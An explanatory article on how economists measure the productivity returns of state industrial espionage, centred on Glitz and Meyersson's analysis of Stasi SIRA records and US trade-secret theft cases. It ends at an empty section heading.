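# Econometric evidence on the productivity returns of state industrial espionage

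## What state industrial espionage is and how its returns are measured

State industrial espionage is the secret acquisition of firms' technical or commercial information by a state, or for a state's benefit. Governments have practised it since at least the sixth century, usually to catch up with a more advanced rival. During the Cold War the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, ran a large programme against West German companies. Since the 2000s American prosecutors have concentrated on thefts that benefit China. When Glitz and Meyersson wrote *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017), they knew of no earlier attempt to measure the effect of such theft on technological progress.

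Some authors reserve "industrial espionage" for companies that spy on competitors and use "economic espionage" for spying on behalf of governments, but Glitz and Meyersson, like historians of East Germany, call the Stasi's work "industrial espionage."

Spies usually take trade secrets. The US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 (as published by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property) defines a trade secret as information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not know it. This can include formulas, designs, computer code and business information. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, describe a case in which no technology was transferred. A manager at a Chinese plant of Orbit Irrigation, an American sprinkler maker, passed the company's pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor, which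 used it to undercut Orbit.

### Private theft, forced transfer and legal copying

State espionage differs from private theft in who benefits. Under section 1831 of the American act, a thief who intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body it controls, faces up to 15 years in prison. Section 1832 covers theft for anyone else's economic benefit, with a maximum of 10 years. A model jury instruction, the Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, reserves section 1831 for cases with evidence that a foreign government sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity. Britain's National Security Act 2023 has a comparable offence, *Obtaining or disclosing trade secrets*, which requires a link to a foreign power.

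Economists' data cover more than this. Kao and Tadepalli count any theft of a firm's proprietary economic information in their collection of foreign espionage cases, whether or not a state ordered it. Their collection includes the Orbit case, although the known beneficiary was a sprinkler company. Estimates from such data therefore combine state-directed theft with private theft that had a foreign buyer.

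They do leave out forced technology transfer, in which a government makes foreign firms hand over technology as a condition of entering its market. The firm knows what it is giving up and can weigh that against the sales it expects, which a victim of spying cannot do.

Legal copying is distinct from espionage. The U.S. Code (2021) excludes reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works) and independent derivation from the "improper means" of getting a trade secret. In practice, a state programme may combine lawful and unlawful methods. According to the historical work that Glitz and Meyersson draw on, East German experts had acquired and reverse-engineered more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360, by 1970. It is hard to say how much of the resulting benefit to credit to spying and how much to reverse engineering.

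### The silkworm eggs

Silk is the standard historical example. In the mid-sixth century, the Byzantine emperor Justinian wanted to stop buying silk from Persia, his enemy. Procopius, in *The Roman Silk Industry, c. 550*, recounts that some monks who had learned silk-making abroad offered to bring Justinian the means to make silk. He promised generous rewards, and the monks returned with silkworm eggs, hatched them and fed the worms on mulberry leaves. In the popular version, which the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) repeats, silk factories soon appeared across the eastern Mediterranean and China lost its monopoly.

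The actual return seems to have come much more slowly. According to Wu (2023), in *Mapping Byzantine Sericulture in the Global Transfer of Technology*, the empire was still buying much of its raw silk abroad in the tenth century, and there is no solid evidence of silk farming there before the eleventh. Wu also thinks the eggs came from around Khotan, an oasis kingdom in Central Asia, rather than China proper. Khotanese farmers let the moth break out of its cocoon, which leaves short fibres that workers must spin. Chinese producers killed the insect first, so they could unwind the cocoon as one continuous thread. Byzantine authors were still describing the Khotanese method in the twelfth to fourteenth centuries. So the monks delivered a working technique along with the worms, but it was the inferior of the two. Anyone measuring Byzantine silk output ten years after the theft would probably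 have found very little.

### Total factor productivity and the gap between two countries

To find out whether stolen technology helped, economists need a measure of technology. Most of them use total factor productivity (TFP), the output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. The usual starting point is the formula

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour and A is TFP. The exponent α is the weight of capital, which Glitz and Meyersson set at 0.33, a conventional value. Dividing by the number of workers and rearranging gives A = y / k^α, with y as output per worker and k as capital per worker.

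Suppose α is one third. A worker in the leading country produces 60 units with 27 units of capital. The cube root of 27 is 3, so TFP is 60 / 3 = 20. A worker in the following country produces 20 units with 8 units of capital. The cube root of 8 is 2, so TFP there is 20 / 2 = 10. The first worker produces three times as much as the second. The extra capital accounts for a factor of 1.5, and the remaining factor of 2 is the difference in TFP.

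Economists calculate A as a remainder, so it includes management, workforce skill and statistical errors as well as technology. The capital figure may also be an estimate. Glitz and Meyersson had no data on each industry's capital stock, so they estimated it from yearly investment, assuming depreciation of 6% a year. The level of the East German figures also depends on how researchers convert East German marks into West German ones. This is one reason to study changes in the difference between the two countries instead of its level, since a constant conversion error drops out of the change.

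Economists normally write the TFP gap as a logarithm, ln(A of the leader / A of the follower). In the example, it is ln(20/10) = 0.69, or 0.69 "log points". A gap of g log points means that the leader's TFP is 100 × (e^g − 1) percent higher than the follower's. In the example, that is 100%, so the leader's TFP is twice the follower's. Glitz and Meyersson put the average gap between West and East Germany in 1989 at 1.06 log points, which means that West German TFP was 189% higher and East German TFP was about 35% of the West German level.

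Converting log points to percentages hardly changes small gaps (0.05 log points is 5.1%) but greatly changes large ones. If a gap grows from 1.06 to 1.16 log points, the leader's advantage rises by 30 percentage points, from 189% to 219%, although the ratio between the two countries rises by only 10.5%.

Percentages also depend on their base. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, the published version of their study, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) conclude that the East-to-West TFP ratio would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without espionage. The American Economic Association reported the same result as productivity "about 15 percent higher" with espionage. Both figures are right because, if the ratio with espionage is set to 100, the ratio without it is 86.7, and 100 is 15.3% more than 86.7. In logarithms, the difference is 0.143 in either direction.

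### The thief's gain, the victim's loss and how long they last

Researchers can study what the thief gained from espionage, what the victim lost, or whether the effect lasted. The thief's gain and the victim's loss can differ widely, so one is not a reliable measure of the other, even though victims' accounts are easier to obtain.

A hypothetical company sells 12 million litres of a special paint a year. Its secret process lets it make a litre for $10, and it charges $20, for a yearly profit of $120 million. A foreign competitor steals the process, but its staff are less practised, so it makes a litre for $12. Competition pushes the price down to $14, and the competitor takes 7 million litres of the market.

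| | Before the theft | After the theft | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's profit | $120 million | $20 million | −$100 million |
| Thief's profit | $0 | $14 million | +$14 million |
| Saving to buyers | – | $72 million | +$72 million |

The victim has lost $100 million and the thief has gained $14 million. Most of the difference has gone to paint buyers. The remaining $14 million is lost to everyone, because 7 million litres now cost $2 more each to make than before.

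Profit and productivity can diverge too. If the theft cut the thief's cost from $18 a litre to $12, the thief now gets 50% more paint from the same spending. That is a very large gain in TFP, whatever happens to profits.

A state can also gain from espionage without any loss to the firms it steals from, if its own firms do not compete with them for the same customers. East and West German firms sold in largely separate markets, and Glitz and Meyersson found that the Stasi's thefts had almost no effect on West German total factor productivity (TFP).

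Measuring how long the effects of espionage last requires separate evidence from measuring their initial size. A stolen process may bring a one-time, permanent increase in productivity, but a stolen chip design may be valuable for only a few years. Once the industry moves to the next generation, the thief must either have learned enough to design its own chip or steal again. The victim's loss lasts until the firm finds a new advantage, which may take much longer if lower revenue leads it to cut research. A three-year estimate is therefore compatible with quite different ten-year totals.

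### From the stolen document to the factory

Many steps separate the theft of technology from a rise in output, and several of them can fail. An East German attempt to make a 1-megabit memory chip, which Glitz and Meyersson recount from the historian Kristie Macrakis's work, shows the usual sequence.

In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, the head of the optics and electronics firm Carl Zeiss Jena, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the chip. Collection took until 1988, when a source codenamed "Zelter" first delivered information on making highly integrated circuits and then delivered a memory chip, and a source called "Joker" obtained the production technology.

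Stasi specialists then registered each item, described its content in keywords and passed it to the state firms and research institutes that might want it. From 1980 they also graded items for value. Where records show grading as a separate, later step, it came about four months after the item arrived.

The receiving firm then had to adapt the material. A process description from a Western plant is written for Western machines, chemicals of a certain purity and suppliers who deliver them, and engineers have to find substitutes for whatever is missing before production can change. Glitz and Meyersson thought it unlikely that new information would affect productivity within a year, and their main estimates use a three-year horizon.

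Success in the later steps depends on the recipient's absorptive capacity, meaning the skills, equipment and organisation needed to use outside knowledge. A firm that already makes a slightly worse chip can read a stolen design and see what to change, but the same design may be nearly useless to a firm that has never made a chip. Whether the most backward industries gain most from theft is an empirical question, because they have the most to learn but also low absorptive capacity.

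Part of the problem is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and documents do not convey. An experienced operator may know by looking that a batch has gone wrong but be unable to write down the rule. For this reason, American industrial spies in Britain around 1800 sought both machines and skilled workers who could run and maintain them. The monks who smuggled silkworm eggs to Justinian had likewise learned the craft first.

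Espionage may also crowd out a country's own research, meaning that the country does less of it because stolen results take its place. A ministry that can get a design from an informant for a fraction of the price of a laboratory may stop paying for the laboratory. This saves money immediately, but research also trains the people who make up absorptive capacity, so a country that cuts it may become worse at using what it steals. A full account of the thief's gain has to subtract the domestic research that would otherwise have taken place.

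### How economists separate the effect of theft from everything else

Spies target leading firms and fast-moving industries, whose performance would have changed anyway, so simply comparing firms that had secrets stolen with firms that did not can overstate or understate the effect of the theft. Economists have three main methods for dealing with this bias.

An event study compares outcomes before and after a dated event with those of similar units that had no such event. Suppose a robbed firm's revenue falls from 100 to 90 over five years while similar firms grow from 100 to 120. Looking at the firm alone, one would put the damage at 10%. An event study takes 120 as the level the firm would otherwise have reached, and puts it at 25%. Kao and Tadepalli apply this method to American firms, comparing each victim with others in its industry in the same year and counting time from the year the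 spying began. The result is only as good as the assumption that victim and comparison firms would have moved in parallel without the theft. Similar movement in the years beforehand supports the assumption without proving it. (The same name also covers a rather different method, which tracks share prices around the news of an event; Searle and Vivian (2021), in *Surprisingly Small*, use it for trade-secret thefts.)

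An instrumental variable is a source of variation in the cause that affects the outcome only through that cause. The Stasi may have sent more spies into industries that it expected to fall behind. Heavy spying would then coincide with a widening gap and look useless even if it helped. Glitz and Meyersson therefore used as their instrument the departures of productive informants, who stopped reporting, for instance, because they retired or lost their jobs. Suppose an industry receives 100 fewer documents because of such departures, and its TFP gap then turns out 0.02 log points wider than otherwise expected. Dividing the second number by the first gives an effect of 0.02 log points per 100 documents. The calculation fails if the departures are connected with productivity in some other way. For example, if West German counterintelligence arrested more informants in industries that were about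 to make rapid progress, the method would exaggerate the benefit of spying. Glitz and Meyersson found no sign of such a policy, though they do not know why individual informants stopped.

A placebo test repeats an analysis where no effect should exist, to expose a false result. Failed thefts provide such cases. David Lee, a technical director at the American paint company Valspar, downloaded trade secrets to take to a new job at the Shanghai office of Nippon Paint, a Japanese competitor. Police arrested him before he could hand them over. If firms like Valspar shrink afterwards as much as firms that did lose their secrets, something other than the loss of secrets is responsible. Kao and Tadepalli ran this test on 38 failed attempts and found no significant decline. The weak point, which they acknowledge, is that firms with poor security may both lose more secrets and do worse for unrelated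 reasons. With only 38 cases, the test could also miss a real effect.

### Why there is so little data

All three methods require a list of thefts, and no complete list exists. Glennon, Gross and Sheer (2021), in *The Effects of Foreign IP Theft on U.S. Firms and Innovation*, point out that both the theft and the stolen property are secret. Some victims never notice the theft, others notice but don't disclose it, and some of the cases that reach court proceed under seal. Even the US government has had trouble persuading firms to share what they know. Glennon and colleagues found 243 cases between 1996 and 2020, but only 62 firms remained after they matched the cases to listed American companies that held patents.

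Known cases are probably unrepresentative. They may involve clumsier spies, or secrets valuable enough for the owner to go to court over, and Kao and Tadepalli say they cannot describe the average theft. Undetected thefts also affect the comparison group. In 2011 Dmitri Alperovitch of the security company McAfee claimed that all of the world's 2,000 largest firms had been compromised, whether or not they knew it. That is surely an exaggeration, but if even a fair share of the firms that an event study treats as unaffected have also been robbed, the study will tend to understate the damage.

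Thieves are harder to find in the records than victims. Many plan to start their own company or to supply a small one that publishes no accounts, and sometimes the recipient is a university or a ministry. Kao and Tadepalli could link only 27 of their 164 cases to a listed recipient, too few to estimate what those companies gained. Economists can therefore use court files mostly to measure losses. To measure a thief's gain directly, they need the thief's own records, which intelligence services do not normally release. The Stasi's database is an exception, and according to Glitz and Meyersson it survived the upheaval of 1989 only by luck.

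## The Stasi records and how economists used them

Shortly after the Second World War, the United States and its allies began to restrict exports to the communist countries, coordinating through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. At first they mainly restricted arms, but over the decades they added "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian products advanced enough to have military uses. They tightened the restrictions further after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981. East Germany could not buy much of the equipment its industry needed, so it relied increasingly on the Stasi to steal the technology.

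The embargo also makes East Germany a convenient case for economists. Foreign knowledge normally enters a country through trade, investment and migration at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of them raised productivity. Little Western knowledge reached East Germany by these routes. In their 2017 working paper, Glitz and Meyersson put West Germany's imports, relative to industrial output, at more than eight times East Germany's. But results from an embargoed planned economy may not carry over to today's market economies, as *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics, mentions.

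### The Stasi's technology branch

The Stasi's foreign intelligence service, which Markus Wolf led from 1952 to 1986, had a Sector for Science and Technology with about 260 full-time staff by the end of 1988. One department collected material on energy, biology and chemistry, one on electronics, and one on machine building and embargoed goods. A fourth evaluated the material. Until 1961 the service could hide agents among the many people moving west. After the Berlin Wall went up, it recruited more in West Germany, especially at universities. Most of its informants were men with engineering or science training, often in mid-level jobs. Peter Alwardt ("Alfred"), for example, was an engineer at the electrical company AEG-Telefunken, and Peter Köhler ("Schulze") worked for Texas Instruments.

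East German firms could order the material they wanted from the Stasi. Carl Zeiss Jena's request for the 1-megabit chip had the number 51,87,00086, in which 51 stood for the firm, 87 for the year it wanted the material and 86 for the application. The computer maker Robotron ordered information on the same chip. The Stasi worked so closely with Carl Zeiss Jena that it opened a branch office there, and historians value the material it gave the firm between 1977 and 1989 at more than 8 million West German marks.

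Some orders arrived late. The source "Joker" obtained the production technology for the 1-megabit memory chip on 3 September 1988. According to the DDR Museum's *GDR 1 megabit memory chip*, Carl Zeiss Jena handed one of these chips to Erich Honecker, East Germany's leader, on 12 September. Joker's material came only nine days earlier, too late to have contributed much to that chip.

Historians also disagree about how much the spying helped. Zatlin's *Out of Sight* follows the career of Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of East Germany's most capable spies. Zatlin argues that the Stasi undermined its intelligence gathering by separating observation from interpretation, and that it wasted considerable time and resources in this case. One career cannot show what happened across a whole economy, but this one is a reason to be cautious about using the amount of material collected to measure how much East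 German industry learned.

### What the database contains

Economists can nevertheless count the items collected. The Stasi indexed incoming material in an electronic database called SIRA. Its science and technology section holds 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989, according to a 2017 working paper by Glitz and Meyersson. Each entry records the item's arrival date, its source and keywords describing it. The yearly inflow fell from 12,145 items in 1971 to 6,740 in 1979, then rose to a peak of 15,658 in 1988. Glitz and Meyersson exclude items from 1968, 1969 and 1989 because SIRA covers those years only partly.

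A few informants supplied a large part of the total. The 2,968 informants counted in the 2017 working paper delivered an average of 52 items each, but the median was 4. The most productive, "Froebel", worked at the East German embassy in Washington and delivered 5,344 items between 1982 and 1989. The 20 most productive informants, whom Glitz and Meyersson list in the appendix to the 2020 article, together supplied 42,499 items, or 22% of those in the database.

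An entry may stand for a report, a set of drawings or a memory chip, and each entry counts as one in the main analysis.

### From keywords to sectors

The productivity data cover 16 sectors: 14 branches of manufacturing, plus mining and utilities. SIRA has no field for the sector, so Glitz and Meyersson had to infer it from the keywords. Stasi evaluators had used 143,005 different keywords, most of them only once. The economists took the 2,000 most common, which make up 63.8% of all keyword entries according to the 2017 working paper, and tried to match each by hand to the sectors it concerned. They could match 55% of them, but not the most common, "Object".

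An item counts once for every sector that at least one of its keywords matches. For example, one item in the 2020 appendix has the keywords electrochemistry, optoelectronics, microelectronics, plasma physics, object, chemistry and crystal growing. It counts as one full item for chemicals and one for electronics. In an alternative version, Glitz and Meyersson divide the item between the two sectors by number of matching keywords. Three keywords match chemicals and four match electronics (electrochemistry matches both), so chemicals gets 3/7 of the item and electronics 4/7.

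The method misses some obvious cases. The appendix includes an item about a bucket-wheel excavator for open-pit mines, which the procedure assigns to no sector. The word "excavator", for example, is not among the 2,000 keywords.

The 2017 working paper assigns 151,627 items to at least one sector. Office appliances, computers and electronics account for 100,279 of these, followed by chemicals (33,409), utilities (23,485) and machine building (23,152).

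As a check, Glitz and Meyersson also labelled 1,000 random items by hand and trained a machine-learning program to classify the rest using every keyword. It classified 71% of a held-out sample correctly, which they considered poor, so they kept the simpler method. The choice makes little difference to the main estimate in the 2017 working paper, which is −0.046 with the program's classification and −0.049 with the simpler method. Splitting items between sectors gives a larger effect, −0.086.

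### Rebuilding East German productivity

East Germany kept its national accounts under a different system from West Germany's, in prices set by planners. After reunification, the Federal Statistical Office began recalculating East German output under Western rules. Heske's *Value Added, Employment and Capital Expenditures in the East German Industry 1950-2000* (2013) extends this work to individual sectors and provides the East German figures used to calculate the productivity gap.

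Heske first expressed output and investment in constant 1985 East German marks, then converted them into 1995 euros. For the conversion, he used the fact that many East German products had a price in East German marks before the monetary union of 1 July 1990 and a price in West German marks after it. For example, a machine that cost 50,000 East German marks before the union and sold for 15,000 West German marks after it would have a ratio of 0.3. The ratios for many such products give a conversion rate for the sector.

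Glitz and Meyersson estimated each sector's starting capital stock by dividing its investment in 1950, the earliest year available, by the sum of the depreciation rate and the average growth rate of investment. If a sector invested 100 million euros that year and its investment grew by 4% a year, with 6% depreciation, the starting stock would be 100 / (0.04 + 0.06) = 1,000 million. For 1951 they would subtract 6% of that stock and add that year's investment of 104 million, which makes 1,044 million. The starting figure is a guess, but errors in it matter much less by 1970 because most of the original capital has depreciated by then.

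The TFP figures depend on the assumed weight of capital and rate of depreciation. In the 2020 appendix, Glitz and Meyersson vary the weight from 0.2 to 0.4 and depreciation from 2% to 10%, and also try values specific to each country and industry. The main estimate stays between −0.042 and −0.054.

### The equation

The main equation, from the 2017 working paper, relates espionage in a sector to the later change in that sector's TFP gap. In slightly simplified notation, for sector j and year t, it is

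change in gap(j, t to t+3) = ρ × S/Y + η × P − θ × gap(j, t) + λ(j) + π(t) + ε

The outcome is the three-year change in ln(West German TFP / East German TFP). A negative number means East Germany narrowed the gap.

S/Y is the number of items on the sector that arrived in the three years up to t, per million euros of the sector's East German output in year t. The coefficient of interest, ρ, should be negative if espionage worked.

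**P** is the patent gap, meaning West German patent applications per million euros of output minus the same figure for East Germany. It stands in for research spending, for which no consistent figures exist. Without P, the estimated benefit of spying might include the results of East German research, since spying and research may have increased together. Leaving P out might also understate the benefit, because a burst of West German research gives spies more to steal while pushing West Germany further ahead.

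**gap(j, t)** is the TFP gap at the start of the three years. Followers often catch up faster when they are further behind, whether or not they spy.

**λ(j)** is a separate constant for each sector, which removes any steady tendency for the gap in, say, textiles to narrow or widen. **π(t)** is a separate constant for each year, which removes the effect of events that shifted the gap by the same amount in every sector. **ε** is the unexplained remainder.

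The outcome is a difference between the two Germanys, so a worldwide advance that raises productivity equally in both countries' chemical industries cancels out. The equation has no term for West German industrial espionage in the East. Glitz and Meyersson found no evidence that it took place on a meaningful scale, and one Stasi general boasted that about 90% of the West's sources in East Germany were double agents.

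For t = 1975, the equation uses items that arrived from 1973 to 1975 to explain how the gap changed between 1975 and 1978. The 15 starting years (1972 to 1986) and 16 sectors give 240 observations. Sectors with more workers get more weight.

With only the sector and year constants, the 2017 estimate of ρ is −0.039. Adding the patent gap moves it to −0.046, and adding the initial gap moves it to −0.049. At −0.049, if a sector received one more item per million euros of output, its gap would shrink by an extra 0.049 log points over the next three years. For a sector with an output of a billion euros, one more item per million is 1,000 more items.

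Glitz and Meyersson report the effect of an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread), which is 1.4 items per million euros and corresponds to 0.069 log points. This choice is generous because most of that spread is between sectors. Electronics averaged 5.3 items per million euros, while food and tobacco averaged 0.18. The sector constants remove such permanent differences, so the estimate relies on changes over time within each sector, which were smaller. In the 2020 appendix, the standard deviation within electronics is 0.61, and no sector reaches 1. An increase of one standard deviation within electronics therefore corresponds to about 0.03 log points.

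### Two ways around the Stasi's choices

The estimate would be misleading if the Stasi sent its spies to sectors where the gap was about to change anyway. Existing informants were hard to redirect, since a chemist with a career at a chemical company could not start reporting on computers. The Stasi mainly changed its focus by placing new recruits. Both instrumental variables in the study use this.

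Glitz and Meyersson base one instrument on informants who were already active in 1970, using the mix of subjects they covered that year to predict later inflows. If 40% of these informants' 1970 items concerned chemicals and 60% electronics, and they delivered 5,000 items between 1973 and 1975, the instrument assigns 2,000 to chemicals and 3,000 to electronics, whatever they actually sent. A decision in 1973 to pursue electronics therefore cannot change the predicted split. The instrument could still be flawed if the Stasi had placed its informants before 1970 with a good idea of which sectors would later speed up or slow down.

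The other instrument uses informants who stopped reporting. It includes only those who had delivered more than 20 items a year, because the Stasi was unlikely to drop such people by choice. If an informant who averaged 60 items a year on chemicals last reported in 1975, the instrument counts 60 missing items a year when predicting the inflow for 1976 to 1978. In the 2017 working paper, a sector received 4.4 fewer items over the next three years for each item a year it lost this way. The lost deliveries alone would account for 3, so the Stasi does not seem to have replaced these informants quickly.

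The 2020 appendix by Glitz and Meyersson gives these results:

| Method | Estimate of ρ | Standard error | Strength of instrument (F) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | −0.049 | 0.013 | – | 0.027 |
| Informants active in 1970 | −0.066 | 0.025 | 61.3 | 0.231 |
| Informants who stopped reporting | −0.121 | 0.035 | 52.7 | 0.135 |

The F-statistic measures how well an instrument predicts the actual inflow, and economists usually want it above 10. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if espionage had no effect.

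Both instruments give a larger effect than the ordinary regression, as one would expect if the Stasi had concentrated on sectors it thought would fall behind. But the differences between the three estimates could easily be due to chance, and Glitz and Meyersson treat the smallest effect, −0.049, as their main result.

The departures of informants are useful only if productivity had nothing to do with why they left. In the appendix, Glitz and Meyersson compare the departures with changes in the output-per-worker gap. There was no clear relationship in the three years when the informants left. In the three-year period that began three years later, the gap widened more in the sectors that had lost more informants. This is consistent with the loss of information widening the gap. It doesn't fully rule out that West German counterintelligence was protecting industries with good prospects, because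 those prospects might also have taken years to show up in the figures.

### The placebo test on 18 countries

When West German firms invent more, spies have more to steal, and West Germany also moves further ahead of other countries. The number of stolen items might therefore simply reflect West German innovation. If so, it should also predict a widening gap between West Germany and countries without access to the stolen material, such as France or Denmark.

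In the 2017 working paper, Glitz and Meyersson ran the same analysis for 18 developed countries, using output per worker and leaving out patents. The estimate for East Germany in this version is −0.038. The pooled estimate for the 18 countries is −0.015, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the countries are tested individually, only Luxembourg shows an effect at the 10% level, in the opposite direction from East Germany's. With 18 tests, one or two results at that level are likely by chance.

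The test counts against the idea that stolen items merely tracked West German innovation, but it is not very precise. The pooled estimate has a standard error of 0.022, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.058 to +0.028 and includes East Germany's −0.038. The test also cannot rule out that the East German government invested heavily in an industry in the same years that it spied on that industry's technology. In that case, the investment would have helped East Germany catch up, and France and Denmark would show no effect.

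### Sixteen sectors and overlapping years

The 240 observations contain much less information than 240 independent ones would. Results in East German chemicals in one year are related to results there in the next, so there are only 16 more or less independent histories. The usual correction for this works well with many groups but tends to overstate certainty when there are few.

Glitz and Meyersson therefore use the wild cluster bootstrap to calculate the p-values in the table. It creates artificial data sets in which espionage has no effect, by randomly flipping the sign of each sector's residuals, and checks how often they produce a result as strong as the real one. The ordinary estimate is significant at the 5% level, with a p-value of 0.027. The two instrumental estimates are not, although they look convincing with conventional standard errors. They have the expected sign but are not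 enough to support the argument by themselves.

The observations also overlap. For example, the change from 1975 to 1978 shares two years with the change from 1976 to 1979. When Glitz and Meyersson keep only the non-overlapping changes that start in 1973, 1976, 1979, 1982 and 1985, the estimate is −0.053 with a p-value of 0.050, which is reassuring for a sample of 80.

Changing the length of the interval weakens the results more. The ordinary estimate is −0.032 over one year, with a p-value of 0.110, and −0.034 over five years, with a p-value of 0.301. A smaller one-year effect makes sense because firms need time to use what they receive. The five-year sample is smaller, which may explain part of the uncertainty. The instrument based on departures fails at both lengths, giving a positive estimate over one year and having no predictive power over five.

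### What to divide by

Dividing the number of items by the sector's output in year t creates a less obvious weakness. If a sector has a bad year, its output falls, so its items per million euros rise even when the Stasi has collected nothing extra. When the sector recovers over the next three years, the gap narrows and espionage appears to have worked. Controlling for the initial gap removes some of this effect, though probably not all of it.

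In the 2020 appendix, Glitz and Meyersson try other ways to measure the inflow, with all the controls included:

| Measure of espionage | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Items per million euros of output in year t | −0.049 | 0.027 |
| Same, with output three years earlier | −0.041 | 0.012 |
| Same, with output in 1970 | −0.024 | 0.037 |
| Same, with average output | −0.042 | 0.031 |
| Items per 100 workers | −0.017 | 0.478 |
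| Thousands of items, not scaled | −0.006 | 0.382 |
| Logarithm of items | −0.026 | 0.553 |

The estimates are in different units, so not all of their sizes can be compared, but their p-values can. The result holds in every version that uses output, including those with a fixed denominator, which one bad year cannot distort. It disappears in the other three. One argument for dividing by output is that a stolen process worth a million euros matters more to a small industry than to a large one. But the number of workers is also a reasonable measure of an industry's size, and it is uncomfortable that the result depends on which measure is used.

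The instrument based on the informants of 1970 weakens more. With output fixed at its 1970 level, its F-statistic drops from 61 to 1.3. Most of its apparent strength therefore seems to come from dividing the actual and predicted items by the same changing output figures, rather than from correctly predicting which sectors the items would be about. The instrument based on departures is also weak, with its F-statistic falling to 4.6.

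### Socialist prices

East German planners set prices for political as well as economic reasons, and the ruling party treated statistics as a propaganda tool. Glitz and Meyersson reply that Heske worked from confidential and unpublished documents, while political manipulation tended to happen later, when the statistics were published. They also cite two earlier German studies that judged the data usable.

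The design also gives some protection against conversion errors. Constant errors drop out of changes in the gap, and the sector constant absorbs errors that grow at a steady rate. Only errors that speed up or slow down along with espionage remain. Such errors are conceivable in electronics, where statisticians had to decide how much better each new product was than the old one. The DDR Museum puts the cost of Carl Zeiss Jena's 1-megabit chip at 100 times that of its Western counterpart, which Toshiba had already been mass-producing for two years. An index that valued such chips at their production cost would have overstated East Germany's progress.

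However, pricing errors in electronics cannot explain the whole result, because the estimate in the 2017 working paper is −0.043 (p = 0.060) without the electronics sector.

An independent comparison partly supports Heske's data. *Comparative Productivity in East and West German Manufacturing Before Reunification* matches individual products and their producer prices, and puts East German value added per hour in manufacturing at 28.6% of the West German level in 1987. Heske's data imply about 27% for output per worker, averaged over all sectors and years in the 2017 working paper. The two sources agree less closely within individual industries. The product-matching study puts machinery and equipment below 20%, while the averages in the 2020 appendix put machine building at about 31%, although the two categories may not cover the same firms. Surprisingly, the same averages show East German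 utilities producing about 21% more per worker than West German ones.

### Spying where change was already under way

Carl Zeiss Jena asked for the 1-megabit chip as part of a state programme to build one. The government had invested heavily in microelectronics since the 1970s, and told the Stasi to infiltrate companies such as IBM and Siemens as part of the same effort. If this was typical, stolen documents arrived when East Germany was also spending heavily on the relevant industry, and the equation's estimate of the documents' effect may include the effect of that spending.

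The patent gap is meant to control for this, but it is a rough measure. Patent counts may not reflect a crash programme to copy an existing product, and in the preferred version of the equation the patent gap has no clear relationship with productivity. Glitz and Meyersson also allow each sector's relative productivity growth to speed up or slow down steadily over the period, which should capture much of the effect of a long-term industrial strategy. In the 2017 working paper, this changes the estimate only from −0.049 to −0.043.

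The instruments should help most here, but their estimates diverge under stricter tests. For output per worker, the appendix by Glitz and Meyersson gives −0.059 with the informants of 1970 as the instrument and −0.119 with the departures. Without electronics, the estimates become +0.002 and −0.181. With a separate trend for each sector, they become −0.004 and −0.270. In both tests, the informant estimates suggest that espionage had no effect, while the departure estimates suggest an effect far larger than the main estimate. The case for an effect of about −0.049 therefore rests mainly on the ordinary regression, and on how fully one thinks its controls capture the government's industrial policy.

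## What stolen technology was worth to East Germany

For the published article, Glitz and Meyersson gave capital a different weight in each country and sector, which changed their main estimate from −0.049 to −0.052 (p = 0.011). By this estimate, a one-standard-deviation rise in the inflow of stolen information, or 1.4 items per million euros of output, cut a sector's log TFP gap by 7.3 percentage points (0.073 log points) over the next three years.

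Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East to West German TFP would have been 13.3% lower for industry as a whole. Based on the working paper's figures for 1989, East German TFP would have been about 30% of the West German level instead of 35%. The American Economic Association puts the return from espionage at roughly 10 billion euros a year, about 13% of what the 16 sectors produced in 1988.

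### Why the total grew between drafts

The estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in espionage hardly changed between the working paper of June 2017 (0.069 log points) and the published article (0.073), but the total for the whole economy more than doubled. The Barcelona School of Economics reports that its intermediate version found the productivity gap would have been 9.5% bigger without espionage. ITIF (2020), an American technology policy think tank, cites the same Barcelona paper as finding that East German productivity would have been 10.3% lower. The two figures can't be converted into each other, so they probably come from different revisions.

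| Version | Total as reported | In log points | East German TFP without espionage |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Gap 6.3 percentage points larger | 0.061 | 5.9% lower |
| Barcelona, according to BSE | Gap 9.5% larger | 0.091 | 8.7% lower |
| Barcelona, according to ITIF | Productivity 10.3% lower | 0.109 | 10.3% lower |
| Published article, 2020 | Ratio 13.3% lower | 0.143 | 13.3% lower |

The conversion of the 9.5% assumes that it refers to the ratio of West German to East German TFP.

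West German TFP was 189% higher than East German TFP in 1989, a ratio of 2.89. An extra 0.061 log points raises that ratio by 6.3%, to 3.07, so the gap would have been about 207%. The June 2017 description of the gap as "6.3 percentage points larger" wrongly suggests about 195%.

Most of the increase since then seems to come from the choice of equation. For the June simulation, Glitz and Meyersson used a separate equation for East German TFP growth, in which one more item per million euros adds only 0.027 log points. They also assumed that East German firms would have done more research of their own if the Stasi had stolen nothing, which reduced the total from 0.083 to 0.061 log points. For the sector simulations in the published appendix, they used the main equation for the gap, whose coefficient is −0.052, and did not mention any extra research by East German firms.

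The main equation restricts patents and the initial level of TFP to the same effect on growth in both countries. When Glitz and Meyersson dropped this restriction in the working paper, the effect of espionage on the gap shrank by a third, from −0.049 to −0.033. A cautious reader could treat the totals as a range, from about 6% to the published figure of about 13%.

### East German gains and West German losses

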